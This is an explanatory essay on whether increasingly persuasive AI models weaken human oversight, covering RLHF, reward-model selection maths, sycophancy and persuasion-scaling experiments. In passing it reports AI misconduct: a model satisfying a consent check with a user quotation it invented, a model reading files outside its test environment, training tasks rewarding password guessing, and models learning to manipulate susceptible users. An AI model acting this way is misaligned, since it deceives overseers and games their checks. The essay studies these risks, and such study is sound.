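# Growing AI persuasiveness and the reliability of human oversight

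## How human judgment is used to train and check AI systems

Large language models are AI systems that learn to predict text from a very large body of writing. This first stage makes a model fluent and gives it a great deal of knowledge, but it does not make the model reliably helpful or correct. Developers therefore add a further stage, post-training, to shape how the model behaves, and they test the result before releasing it. During post-training and testing, people judge which of two answers is better, whether a new version improves on the old one, and whether a finished piece of work is fit to use.

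People can only approve answers that look right to them, and models are becoming more persuasive. If a model can persuade people to accept wrong answers, their approval becomes weaker evidence that an answer is right, and training on that approval may reinforce this behaviour. Some researchers expect growing persuasiveness to make human judgment less reliable. Others think persuasiveness will level off, or that the outcome depends mainly on how developers organise the judging.

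### Where a person's verdict counts

A judgment-based signal is any human approval, rating or review decision that helps to train, select or release an AI system. The person who gives it is a reviewer, and researchers call that person a rater when the signal is used in training.

Raters are mostly contract workers. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) collects company disclosures about them. OpenAI reported in 2022 that roughly half of its raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. It had selected them for agreement with its own researchers' judgments. Employers often pay raters per example, which encourages them to rush.

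Developers also use human verdicts to help choose between versions of a model. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, users type a request, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Companies run private comparisons too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models clearer communicators than their predecessors. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), a tester had several models build a game from a single request, and Opus 5.5 came first for its graphics and polish. These verdicts may well be sound, but clarity and polish can also make weak work look strong.

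People also decide whether to release a model. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, one team at Anthropic in early 2026 evaluated specific capabilities and a second team criticised the findings, which then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer before the chief executive decided.

After a model is released, people review its work before anyone relies on it. For example, Anthropic sells a security product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for a person to review. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes advice for users who approve the steps of an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) as it works. This approval can fail without the model persuading anyone. Anthropic found one case in its internal use where a check required the user's explicit consent before a deletion, and Claude Fable 5.1 satisfied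 the check with a quotation the user had never written.

### Training from human feedback

The standard method of training AI systems on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper and colleagues divide it into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to that feedback, and optimising the AI system against the reward model.

The model writes two answers to a question, and a human rater chooses the one they prefer. The developer stores the question, both answers and the choice, and repeats this for many questions. The stored data doesn't include the rater's reason. The rater may have checked that the answer was correct, or may simply have liked its confident tone.

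Asking a person about every answer that the model produces in training would cost far too much. The developer therefore trains a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would say. The reward model gives each answer a score. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, a common formula converts the difference into the predicted probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

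When two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% probability of being chosen by a rater. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The developer then uses the reward model to train the original model. The original model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the original model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty usually discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point, because the reward model's scores are least reliable for text unlike anything the raters saw. In practice, developers repeat the whole cycle. A related method, direct preference optimisation, trains on the raters' choices without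 a separate reward model. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of ways to assess quality, describes both methods as standard tools.

The approach is attractive because people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one or define one in code. But it does not directly measure whether an answer is true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between the quality developers want, the rating a person gives in limited time, and the automatic score used in place of that rating.

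In their programming experiment, a crude automatic score designed to imitate evaluators predicted their verdicts better than a program's actual correctness did. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it. A pilot study had found that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, so the score recorded only whether a program passed the two easiest tests available. The score had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.49 for actual correctness. Two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, only slightly higher than the score's 0.59.

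### What developers now leave to machines

By 2026, human raters supplied only part of the training signal. Software can check some results, such as whether a program passes its tests, without a person judging each answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes graders in training that may be language models or fixed rules.

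Much work has no such check. For this work, *JudgmentBench* identifies two dominant forms of supervision, preferences and rubrics. A rubric is a written list of criteria, such as "states the notice period correctly", against which a person or an AI judge scores an answer. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes a method that uses each question and a reference answer to generate a rubric for that question, then rewards the model for meeting it. The paper also cites a system that replaced human feedback entirely with an AI judge's verdicts in simulated training.

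Rubric methods often still depend on human judgments. *Many Voices, One Reward* points out that they frequently need reference answers or preference data to get started. In *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), one model writes the criteria and another scores each answer separately, and training rewards both when the scores match people's ranking of the answers. A bias in those rankings could therefore pass into the rubric, where it would look like a neutral standard.

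The size of the human share remains unclear. Anthropic's card states that crowd workers help through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" (trying to provoke bad behaviour), but gives no figure for their contribution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has the same wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the training section of the November card.

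Safety testing now relies partly on AI judgment as well. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, an investigator model probed the new model in about 4,100 sessions, and a separate judge model scored its behaviour on several dozen dimensions. People wrote most of the roughly 2,100 scenarios. Experts also read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts the assessment generated. Anthropic had an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, review a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, which examines whether the new model behaves as its developer intends. The company published the review and agreed with its broad conclusions.

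Automatic rewards can still be wrong, and in one case manual review caught the error. Some training tasks showed the model a login screen but supplied no valid credentials, and the scoring favoured attempts that guessed a common password or found another way past the screen. Anthropic then audited every environment (a simulated setting in which the model practises tasks) in its computer-use training. Around half either encouraged such shortcuts or made them possible, and the company withdrew these from future training runs until it could improve them.

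People outside AI companies also help check their systems. Anthropic acknowledges that external evaluators, not its internal evaluations, caught several recent incidents, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before the model's release. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of hallucinations, or invented facts, on cases that users had flagged.

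To make decisions about dangerous capabilities, Anthropic uses automated tests, attacks on the model by outside experts, and uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps people at a task. Someone then has to judge what the results mean as a whole. Mowshowitz describes this step as "a function of vibes", but grants that it mostly leads to good decisions.

Staff at the leading developers appear to rate a smaller share of individual answers than the classic method implies, and to spend more effort on scenarios, criteria, spot checks and release decisions. Each of these judgments has a larger effect. For example, approving a faulty grader affects every answer it scores, while misjudging a single answer adds only one bad example.

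### Persuasion, manipulation and sycophancy

Persuasion means changing what a person believes or decides by communicating with them, whether or not the conclusion is true. A doctor who explains a scan and convinces a patient to have an operation has persuaded the patient, and so has a salesman who talks a customer into a useless warranty.

Manipulation is a narrower kind of influence that bypasses or exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning, for instance through invented evidence, false urgency or the concealment of a fact that would have changed their mind. Whether influence is manipulative depends on the method used, not on whether the conclusion is true. The boundary is hard to draw for AI systems. Casper and colleagues note that models trained with RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can win them better ratings. A reviewer who is persuaded this way has accepted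 a wrong answer, whether or not the model's behavior counts as manipulation.

Developers test for manipulation, but their methods are limited. In a simulated influence campaign, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

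Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy. It differs from persuasion in that the model goes along with a person's view instead of changing it. Suppose a tenant wrongly believes that a landlord must return a deposit within a week. A persuasive model might convince the tenant of the correct deadline, while a sycophantic one would agree that a week is right. The tenant could rate either answer highly, so a high rating alone is not enough to tell whether the model was persuasive or sycophantic.

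### How far opinions move and how often wrong work passes

Persuasion experiments usually measure how much people's opinions change. Some participants read a message or talk to a model, a control group does not, and everyone then rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' averages. If the control group averages 50 and the other group 58, the effect is 8 percentage points. The researchers do not need to know whether the statement is true, and many political questions have no established correct answer.

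The false approval rate is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts as right, so measuring it requires an answer key. Wen and colleagues, who call it the human false positive rate, asked evaluators how confident they were that an output was correct and counted anything above 50% as approval. They reported it separately from the overall approval rate, which also rises when a model gets more answers right, and from the overall error rate, which also counts correct outputs that evaluators reject. To compare a model before and after RLHF, they used only questions that both versions had answered wrongly. The rate rose in their experiments, but a rise in persuasive effect does not by itself mean that the false approval rate has risen.

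Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and gives an argument for each answer. A later version gives the same answers, but only its arguments for the correct ones are better.

| Version | Shift in agreement, 80 correct answers | Shift in agreement, 20 wrong answers | Persuasive effect, all 100 | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 10 points | 5 points | 9 points | 6 of 20 (30%) |
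| Later | 25 points | 5 points | 21 points | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The persuasive effect more than doubles, but reviewers accept no more wrong answers than before. Approval can even become a better sign that an answer is correct. If reviewers accepted 6 wrong answers from each version, along with 56 correct answers from the earlier version and 72 from the later one, wrong answers would fall from about 10% of approvals (6 of 62) to about 8% (6 of 78).

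False approval can also rise while opinions stay the same. When a sycophantic answer repeats a reviewer's own mistake, the reviewer approves something false without changing their mind. A program with a hidden bug may pass a reviewer's simple tests without any argument in its favor. A model that becomes better at arguing for any answer, right or wrong, could increase both false approval and opinion change. A study that finds larger shifts in political opinion therefore does not show whether the same model would get more faulty code past a reviewer.

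## The view that more persuasive models will wear down human judgment

The argument that persuasive models will wear down human judgment starts from the difficulty of checking answers. A developer can find out whether an answer convinced a rater by asking the rater, but finding out whether it is correct may take an expert several hours. Training a model to be convincing is therefore much easier than training it to be right, and developers who intend to train for correctness may train for persuasiveness instead.

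### Early statements of the worry

Beth Barnes made this argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), before chatbots were in wide use. She wrote that developers can train a persuasive model if they "just ask labellers if they were persuaded", whereas training a model to explain things correctly requires experts to check the explanations. She estimated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour, with participants reporting their opinions afterwards.

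In the post, Barnes argued that if developers train assistants on customers' reactions, the assistants will tend to tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions, even if no one sets out to build a persuasive system. In one of her scenarios, users respond best to an assistant that gives compelling arguments for their own position and weak versions of the other side's, so assistants learn to do this more.

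Barnes was unsure how large the danger was, but guessed that it was about a tenth as large as the danger from more standard failures to control AI. She called persuasion "highly competent" if people come to trust the AI above other sources about half the time, even when they know it may be lying. She gave a 15% chance that persuasion at this level would become feasible at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. She described her figures as very made-up.

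She also pointed out that what people say right after a conversation may differ from what they really believe. This is a serious obstacle for a campaigner who wants to change minds permanently, but it matters less in training from human feedback, where the developer records only the rater's immediate verdict.

Casper and colleagues list the problem in their 2023 survey under the heading "Humans can be misled, so their evaluations can be gamed". They class it as fundamental, which means that fully solving it would require a method other than RLHF. They class careless mistakes by raters as tractable, because better procedures could reduce them. Misleading answers are harder to address because a model can gain from any difference between what people approve of and what is good.

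Reinforcement learning may also produce methods of persuasion that nobody designed. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion, Jones and Bergen (2024) compare this kind of training to teaching a system to play Go or fly a helicopter better than its developers can. A model trained this way to persuade people might use methods "unfathomable to human operators". The supply of human ratings may not limit the amount of training data, since the review cites evidence that language models' judgments of persuasiveness correlate fairly well with people's.

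### The argument step by step

The case rests on five premises, four of them empirical.

1. Developers use human approval to train, select and release models. (Empirical.)
2. Reviewers cannot fully check much of the work they judge, so their approval depends partly on how convincing it is. (Empirical.)
3. An answer can be convincing for reasons that have nothing to do with its quality. (Empirical.)
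4. When approval depends partly on persuasiveness, selecting for high approval also selects for persuasiveness. (Mathematical.)
5. Models become more convincing faster than reviewers become better at checking. (Empirical, and partly a forecast.)

If all five hold, approval tells developers less about quality with each generation of models, and training on approval adds to the problem.

Developers' documents support the premise that developers rely on human approval, although they now ask people to rate a smaller share of individual answers. There is also good evidence that reviewers miss errors. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

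Researchers disagree more about how easily superficial features persuade people. Jones and Bergen describe a long-running debate between those who see people as credulous and those who think people are canny, at least about beliefs with practical consequences. If people are mostly canny, persuasiveness has little influence on what they approve, and the argument is much weaker.

The forecast is the most disputed premise. Models could become much more persuasive without harming oversight if reviewers' tools and methods improved just as quickly.

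### How selection rewards persuasion

A small calculation shows how the selection effect works. Suppose a rater scores each answer by this formula:

S = Q + kP

Q is the answer's true quality. P is its persuasiveness, which here means only the part of its appeal unrelated to quality. The number k is the weight of persuasiveness in the score. At k = 0 the rater responds only to quality, and at k = 2 persuasiveness counts twice as much as quality. Q and P are independent, and each follows the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1. A model writes 16 answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

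The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + k²). The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winning answer's score averages 1.77·√(1 + k²). Quality accounts for 1/(1 + k²) of the variance in scores and, because the distributions are normal, for the same fraction of a high score on average. Multiplying the winner's average score by this fraction gives its average quality, 1.77/√(1 + k²).

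| Weight on persuasiveness (k) | Average quality of the chosen answer | Average persuasiveness | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 3.95 |

As k rises from 0 to 2, the winning score more than doubles, while the quality of the winning answer falls by more than half. The developer could make up the loss by generating more answers, but matching the quality that 16 answers give at k = 0 would take about 100 answers at k = 1 and about 15,000 at k = 2.

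Selection still improves quality in all three cases. An answer picked at random has an average quality of 0, so even at k = 2 the developer gains 0.79. Persuasive answers are no worse than others in this calculation, so a high score is still evidence of quality, though weaker. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives a general version of this result for a score that equals true quality plus independent noise. Under the paper's assumptions, average quality always rises with the score.

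Either the AI model or the rater can cause k to rise. Doubling the differences in persuasiveness between a model's answers has the same effect as doubling the weight the rater gives to persuasiveness. But if every answer becomes more persuasive by the same amount, comparisons between them do not change.

A general rise in persuasiveness does change decisions to accept or reject a single piece of work. If k = 1 and a reviewer accepts anything that scores above 2, an answer of average quality passes about 2% of the time. That rises to about 16% if every answer gains one point of persuasiveness. Release decisions and reviews of finished work are often of this kind, so greater persuasiveness could affect them even if the comparisons used in training stayed sound.

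Recent experiments suggest that the calculation resembles some real training. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and used a large reward model in place of a human judge. They then trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The gains closely matched the theoretical prediction for choosing among independent normal draws using noisy preferences. However, the experiments treated the large reward model's scores as true quality, so they could not detect whether persuasive writing inflated those scores.

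### When selection makes answers worse

The calculation assumes that extreme persuasiveness is as rare as extreme quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, a model can reach arbitrarily high scores while its answers are no better than before training. If persuasiveness were heavy-tailed, a few answers would be so convincing that picking the top score would select them whatever their quality. The two open reward models they examined mostly showed no sign of heavy tails, which suggests that errors of this kind were not yet common.

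Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that error and quality are probably not independent in practice. For persuasion this may be the bigger problem, because making an answer more convincing can mean making it worse. A correct answer that admits its uncertainty may convince fewer people than one that leaves the doubt out. Let ρ be the correlation between Q and P, which is negative when the more persuasive answers tend to be worse. The chosen answer's average quality becomes:

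1.77·(1 + kρ) / √(1 + k² + 2kρ)

At k = 2 and ρ = −0.5, selection does not improve quality. At ρ = −0.8, the chosen answer has an average score of 2.37 but an average quality of −0.79, which is worse than picking at random. Generating more answers lowers quality further. Selection lowers quality only when kρ is below −1, so the rater has to give persuasiveness more weight than quality and the trade-off between the two has to be fairly strong.

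The correlation can also be positive, for instance because clear, well-supported answers are both better and more convincing. At k = 2 and ρ = 0.5, average quality is 1.33, compared with 0.79 when quality and persuasiveness are independent.

A trade-off can arise whenever resources are limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a recommendation system that has to divide users' limited attention among advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, varied content and the well-being of the community. Its designers measure only the first two. Optimising those raises total value at first and then lowers it, because the gains increasingly come from reducing the other two. An answer of limited length involves a similar trade-off, since a paragraph of reassurance takes up space that a caveat or a worked check could have filled.

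Gao and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall when they optimised language models against reward models. They attribute the fall mainly to the reward models' poor performance on unfamiliar text, so it does not show that people were persuaded. They also found that a model with 6 billion parameters exploited the reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion, which counts somewhat against the erosion view. But they warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate the score, and that the pattern may not hold for stronger ones.

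In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that an imperfect objective eventually becomes dangerous as a system grows more capable. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system will produce catastrophic outcomes if it pursues a fixed objective that judges only results. In one of their examples, a coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would do little damage there, because getting a change accepted takes considerable skill. The result applies to objectives learned from human choices, but only while those objectives stay fixed.

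### Why a model needs no intention to deceive

The calculation doesn't depend on what the AI model knows or wants. Even if 16 strangers who all meant to help had written the 16 answers, the rater would still tend to pick a persuasive one. If the developer then trains a model on the chosen answers, their style becomes more common.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general version. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers makes a trait more common if answers with that trait are over-represented among the high scorers, and a similar condition holds for an idealised form of RLHF. They applied this to sycophancy. If raters favour answers that agree with a user's false belief, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, and optimisation makes agreement more frequent. This increase almost disappears when a model gives the right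 answer regardless of what the user believes, because there are then hardly any agreeing answers to select.

Real preference data seem to contain this bias. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Anthropic's data, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

Human raters can be misled even without language. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object, using ratings from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the raters and the object instead of towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference. It learned this without any concept of a rater or a false belief.

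Jones and Bergen define deception without reference to intention, and call it strategic when a system produces falsehoods selectively, when its rewards or instructions favour them. Raters may reward answers that only seem helpful, believing that they are helpful, and training then pushes the model towards seeming helpful.

Reinforcement learning can go further than choosing among 16 existing answers. Each update changes the model that writes the next answers, so many small gains in persuasiveness can add up to a style that no person wrote or asked for.

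### Why the failure is hard to notice

Developers who train models on human approval often use human approval to check the results. Casper and colleagues point out that failures in training and evaluation will then be correlated. At k = 2, a developer who looked only at the scores would see an average of 3.95 and conclude that the chosen answers were excellent. Rescaling the scores to a common spread would completely hide the fall in quality, because the winner would then score 1.77 at every value of k.

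Recruiting new raters does not help if the same features sway them too. The developer needs a check that works differently, such as a second camera angle for the robotic hand or a hidden set of tests for a program. But developers rely on human judgment most heavily where they lack such a check. If a reliable one were easy to run, they could use it in training as well.

### Whether raters would learn and adapt

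A rater who discovers that a confident answer was wrong will probably check the next one more carefully, which lowers k in the calculation. Jones and Bergen cite a survey in which ChatGPT users who had encountered more misleading content verified claims more often.

Developers can also correct their models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support this objection formally. In their setting, optimising a fixed and incomplete measure eventually leaves people worse off, but optimising a measure that people revise at regular intervals can leave them better off. The proof by Marklund and colleagues assumes a fixed objective, so it does not cover measures that people revise.

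However, adaptation depends on finding out about mistakes. The ChatGPT users in the survey could report only the errors they had noticed. A rater who approves a subtly flawed legal analysis may never hear about the flaw. Revising a measure at intervals also requires someone to see which qualities have suffered.

Experience can even make people less careful. A reviewer who has found a hundred answers correct has good reason to check the next one less closely. Barnes imagined an assistant that is reliable on everyday questions, where users can check its answers, and that about half of them come to trust more than their friends on questions they cannot check. She gave this a 30% chance, on the same timescale as her other estimate. The post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people wrongly picture persuasion as a salesman trying to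 win them over. It says that believing the AI will be in people's interest, and that the main question is whether they notice when something is off.

Once raters distrust a confident tone, training may also start to reward whatever still convinces them. Jones and Bergen describe an experiment by Williams and colleagues, who trained models on feedback from simulated users and made some of those users susceptible to manipulation. The models learned to manipulate the susceptible users, even when these made up only 2% of the total. In a therapy task, the models behaved manipulatively with 95% of susceptible users and 2% of the others. Further safety training and filtering had limited success and encouraged subtler manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment cannot show how quickly real raters would notice the manipulation.

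New ratings solve only part of the problem. Gao and colleagues argue that periodically retraining the reward model reduces losses from unfamiliar text, but not from independent noise, which enters the score in the same way as kP. New ratings can also become less informative over time. Casper and colleagues warn that features the reward model overrates become more common in the answers raters see, while features it underrates disappear. For example, raters can't choose plain, careful answers if the language model has stopped writing them.

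Raters could try to correct for persuasiveness by marking down answers that seem too polished. To do this well, they would have to tell how much of an answer's appeal comes from its quality, which is the judgment they were already struggling to make. Where clear writing and sound reasoning go together, a rater who penalises polish will also reject some of the best answers.

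## The view that persuasion levels off

The levelling-off view is that persuasiveness has a limit and current models are already fairly close to it. Models' persuasiveness would then stay roughly constant while reviewers' tools and methods kept improving, so approval could become more informative over time. This contradicts the forecast behind the argument that persuasion will weaken human judgment, which is that models will become more convincing faster than reviewers become better at checking.

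Unlike proving a theorem and most other skills that models learn, persuasion depends on how another person responds. Listeners have their own knowledge, loyalties and interests, and on familiar questions they have already heard most of the arguments. Once a message clearly makes the best arguments, a more skilled writer may have little to add. Consistent with this, the largest experiment on model size and short messages found that a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) persuaded readers about as much as commercial models thought to be at least 40 times larger.

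### Three different ceilings

The claim that persuasion has a ceiling can mean three things. The first is that the best human persuaders mark the limit, so AI might match a champion debater but not do much better. The second is that the format limits persuasion, since a 200-word message has room for only a few points and its writer cannot answer the reader's objections. The third is that listeners may move only so far on a given question, no matter who talks to them or for how long.

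A model could pass the limit of human skill by doing things people cannot, such as recalling evidence on any topic in a second. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI has already passed that limit in written conversation. A model can also get past the limits of one format by switching to another. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that in a large British study, conversations with AI were 41 to 52 percent more convincing than a 200-word message.

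The view that persuasion levels off ultimately depends on a limit to how far listeners can be moved, because only that kind of limit would hold for every persuader in every format. It is also the hardest limit to measure. If an experiment moves people by 10 points, they can move at least that far, but something else might still move them further.

### Twenty-four models and one short message

The main evidence for a ceiling comes from *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 24 language models. Twenty-two were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, were leading commercial models at the time. The researchers gave every open-weight model the same extra training on 10,000 examples of following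 instructions, so that differences in post-training would not distort the comparison.

Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college or privatising more of veterans' healthcare, for a total of 720 messages. In April and May 2024 the researchers recruited 25,982 US adults online and randomly assigned each to one issue. About three-quarters read one AI message, 5% read a human-written message that had proved persuasive in earlier research, and 20% read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the position on a scale from 0 to 100.

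A message from a model of average size moved readers 5.77 percentage points towards the position it argued for. This effect grew by 1.26 points (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.87) for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, which is about 0.9 points for each doubling in size and 2.9 points for each tenfold increase.

This is log-linear scaling, in which equal gains in persuasiveness require ever larger increases in model size. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and so does going from 100 billion to a trillion. The differences among the better models were too small to distinguish from chance. Neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, the open model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

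Results also varied by issue. Messages about affirmative action had relatively little effect on people's views, and larger models made them only slightly more persuasive. Messages about veterans' healthcare had a much larger effect, which increased more with model size. In an earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) suggest that people are easier to persuade on less prominent issues.

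### From diminishing returns to a ceiling

A log-linear trend has no ceiling. If the researchers' trend continued to 30 trillion parameters, a hundred times the size they assumed for the two commercial models, the predicted persuasive effect would rise by another 5.8 points. They base their argument for a ceiling on two further analyses, neither of which they preregistered.

The first compared several curves and found that the best fit was a log-logistic curve, which rises and then flattens as size increases. This curve implied that a model with 3 trillion parameters would gain less than 1 point over one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would gain 1.25 points. A power law, which keeps rising, would have implied a gain of perhaps as much as 5 points.

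The data slightly favour the flattening, log-logistic curve. When the researchers predicted each model's result from the results of the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve, 1.47 for the log-linear one and 1.51 for the power law. On one standard measure of fit, the log-logistic curve was clearly better than both. On another, which penalises extra complexity more heavily, it was almost level with the log-linear curve. The upper end of the curve also depends on two commercial models whose size is unknown. The researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each, and when they tried an unconfirmed figure of 1.7 trillion instead, the evidence for flattening became stronger.

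The choice of curve makes a large difference to a ten-year forecast. Jones and Bergen count roughly five tenfold increases in the size of the largest language models between 2017 and 2023. They expect each further tenfold increase to make single messages less than 1 point more persuasive, so they conclude that even if growth continued at that pace, the gain over ten years would be less than 10 points. At the log-linear rate of 2.9 points per tenfold increase, the same growth would add about 24 points.

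### Coherence and staying on topic

In the second analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues examined why larger models were more persuasive. They gave each message one point for being legible, one for being on the assigned topic and one for arguing for the assigned side, and called the total "task completion". Two of the researchers scored a sample of 200 messages by hand, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4 matched the human scores 96% of the time and then scored the full set.

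Models that averaged 2 or less on task completion did not persuade, while persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Message length, readability, vocabulary variety, and moral or emotional language did not significantly predict persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for task completion, the effect of model size shrank towards zero and was no longer significant. Larger models may therefore have done better simply because they wrote a usable argument every time, while the smallest ones often went off topic or argued for the wrong side.

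If larger models are more persuasive only because they more reliably write a clear 200-word argument for the right side, persuasion should level off once a model does this every time. Both commercial models already scored a perfect 3, so greater size could not improve their coherence any further.

The explanation is plausible but not established. The researchers did not assign task completion at random, so it may only accompany some other quality that they did not measure. The score also has a maximum of 3 points, which a competent argument already receives, so it cannot show whether future models will find better arguments. The paper's wording became more cautious between versions. The 2024 preprint reported a "log scaling law" and an "imminent ceiling", while the published version says that single messages "may soon reach an effective ceiling" and calls task completion a potential explanation.

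The researchers also limit the result to one political message written by a model with no information about the reader and no special training in persuasion. They put the ceiling at about 12 points across issues, and note that it could be higher for models trained to persuade. This matters for oversight because the erosion argument is about models trained to win approval.

### Psychological limits on listeners

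The social psychologist William McGuire argued in the 1960s that a message persuades only if the reader takes it in and yields to it. Suppose 40% of readers take in a garbled message and 15% of those yield. The message then persuades 6% of readers. A clear version that everyone takes in would persuade 15%, if the same share yielded. After that, better writing can help only by making more people yield. The task-completion result fits this account, since coherence helps readers take in a message more than it makes them yield.

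Several experiments suggest that it is hard to make people yield more to a message. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages using personal data about each reader. These were no more persuasive overall than untargeted messages. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message. If changing the technique makes no difference, people's own resistance to persuasion may be what limits the effect.

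Research on human-designed persuasion methods also supports this view. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pools 77 treatments meant to reduce Americans' hostility towards the opposing party. The treatments shifted feelings by an average of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* surveys well-known persuasion techniques and finds weak evidence for several of them. For example, in one experiment people's tendency to return a favour had weakened considerably after a week.

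However, small effects can also mean that the persuaders were weak, and later results suggest that people can be persuaded more than these studies imply. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the British study of 76,977 people, found a clear advantage for conversation, unlike the smaller study by Argyle and colleagues. Its most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI.

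These results do not rule out a limit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* mentions theories of human communication that predict "hard psychological limits to human persuadability". But it also draws on some of the same theorists to predict that conversation is especially persuasive. If a limit exists, it is probably well above what one short message can achieve.

Part of any limit on persuasion comes from the scale used to measure it. Someone who already rates their agreement at 90 out of 100 can rise by only 10 points, however good the argument. An average across all participants therefore makes persuasion look closer to its limit than it is for people who disagreed at the start.

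### The argument from evolution

People have always had reasons to persuade others and to avoid being fooled. According to the evolutionary argument, natural selection has therefore shaped persuasion for a very long time, while it has hardly shaped skills such as advanced mathematics. If so, people should already be close to the best possible persuaders and good at resisting persuasion, and AI would have much less room to outdo them at persuasion than at mathematics.

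If persuaders and listeners have been improving in step, persuasion will usually fail, but that does not mean persuaders have reached their limit. A persuader with abilities that listeners have never had to defend against could do much better.

AI has some abilities of this kind. Jones and Bergen point out that language models have been trained on far more facts, opinions and advice about persuasion than any person could encounter. Models also don't face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that discourage people from deceiving each other, and human defences may rely on those consequences. For example, the effort a stranger puts into a long, careful reply is some evidence that they mean it, but a model can produce the same reply with very little effort.

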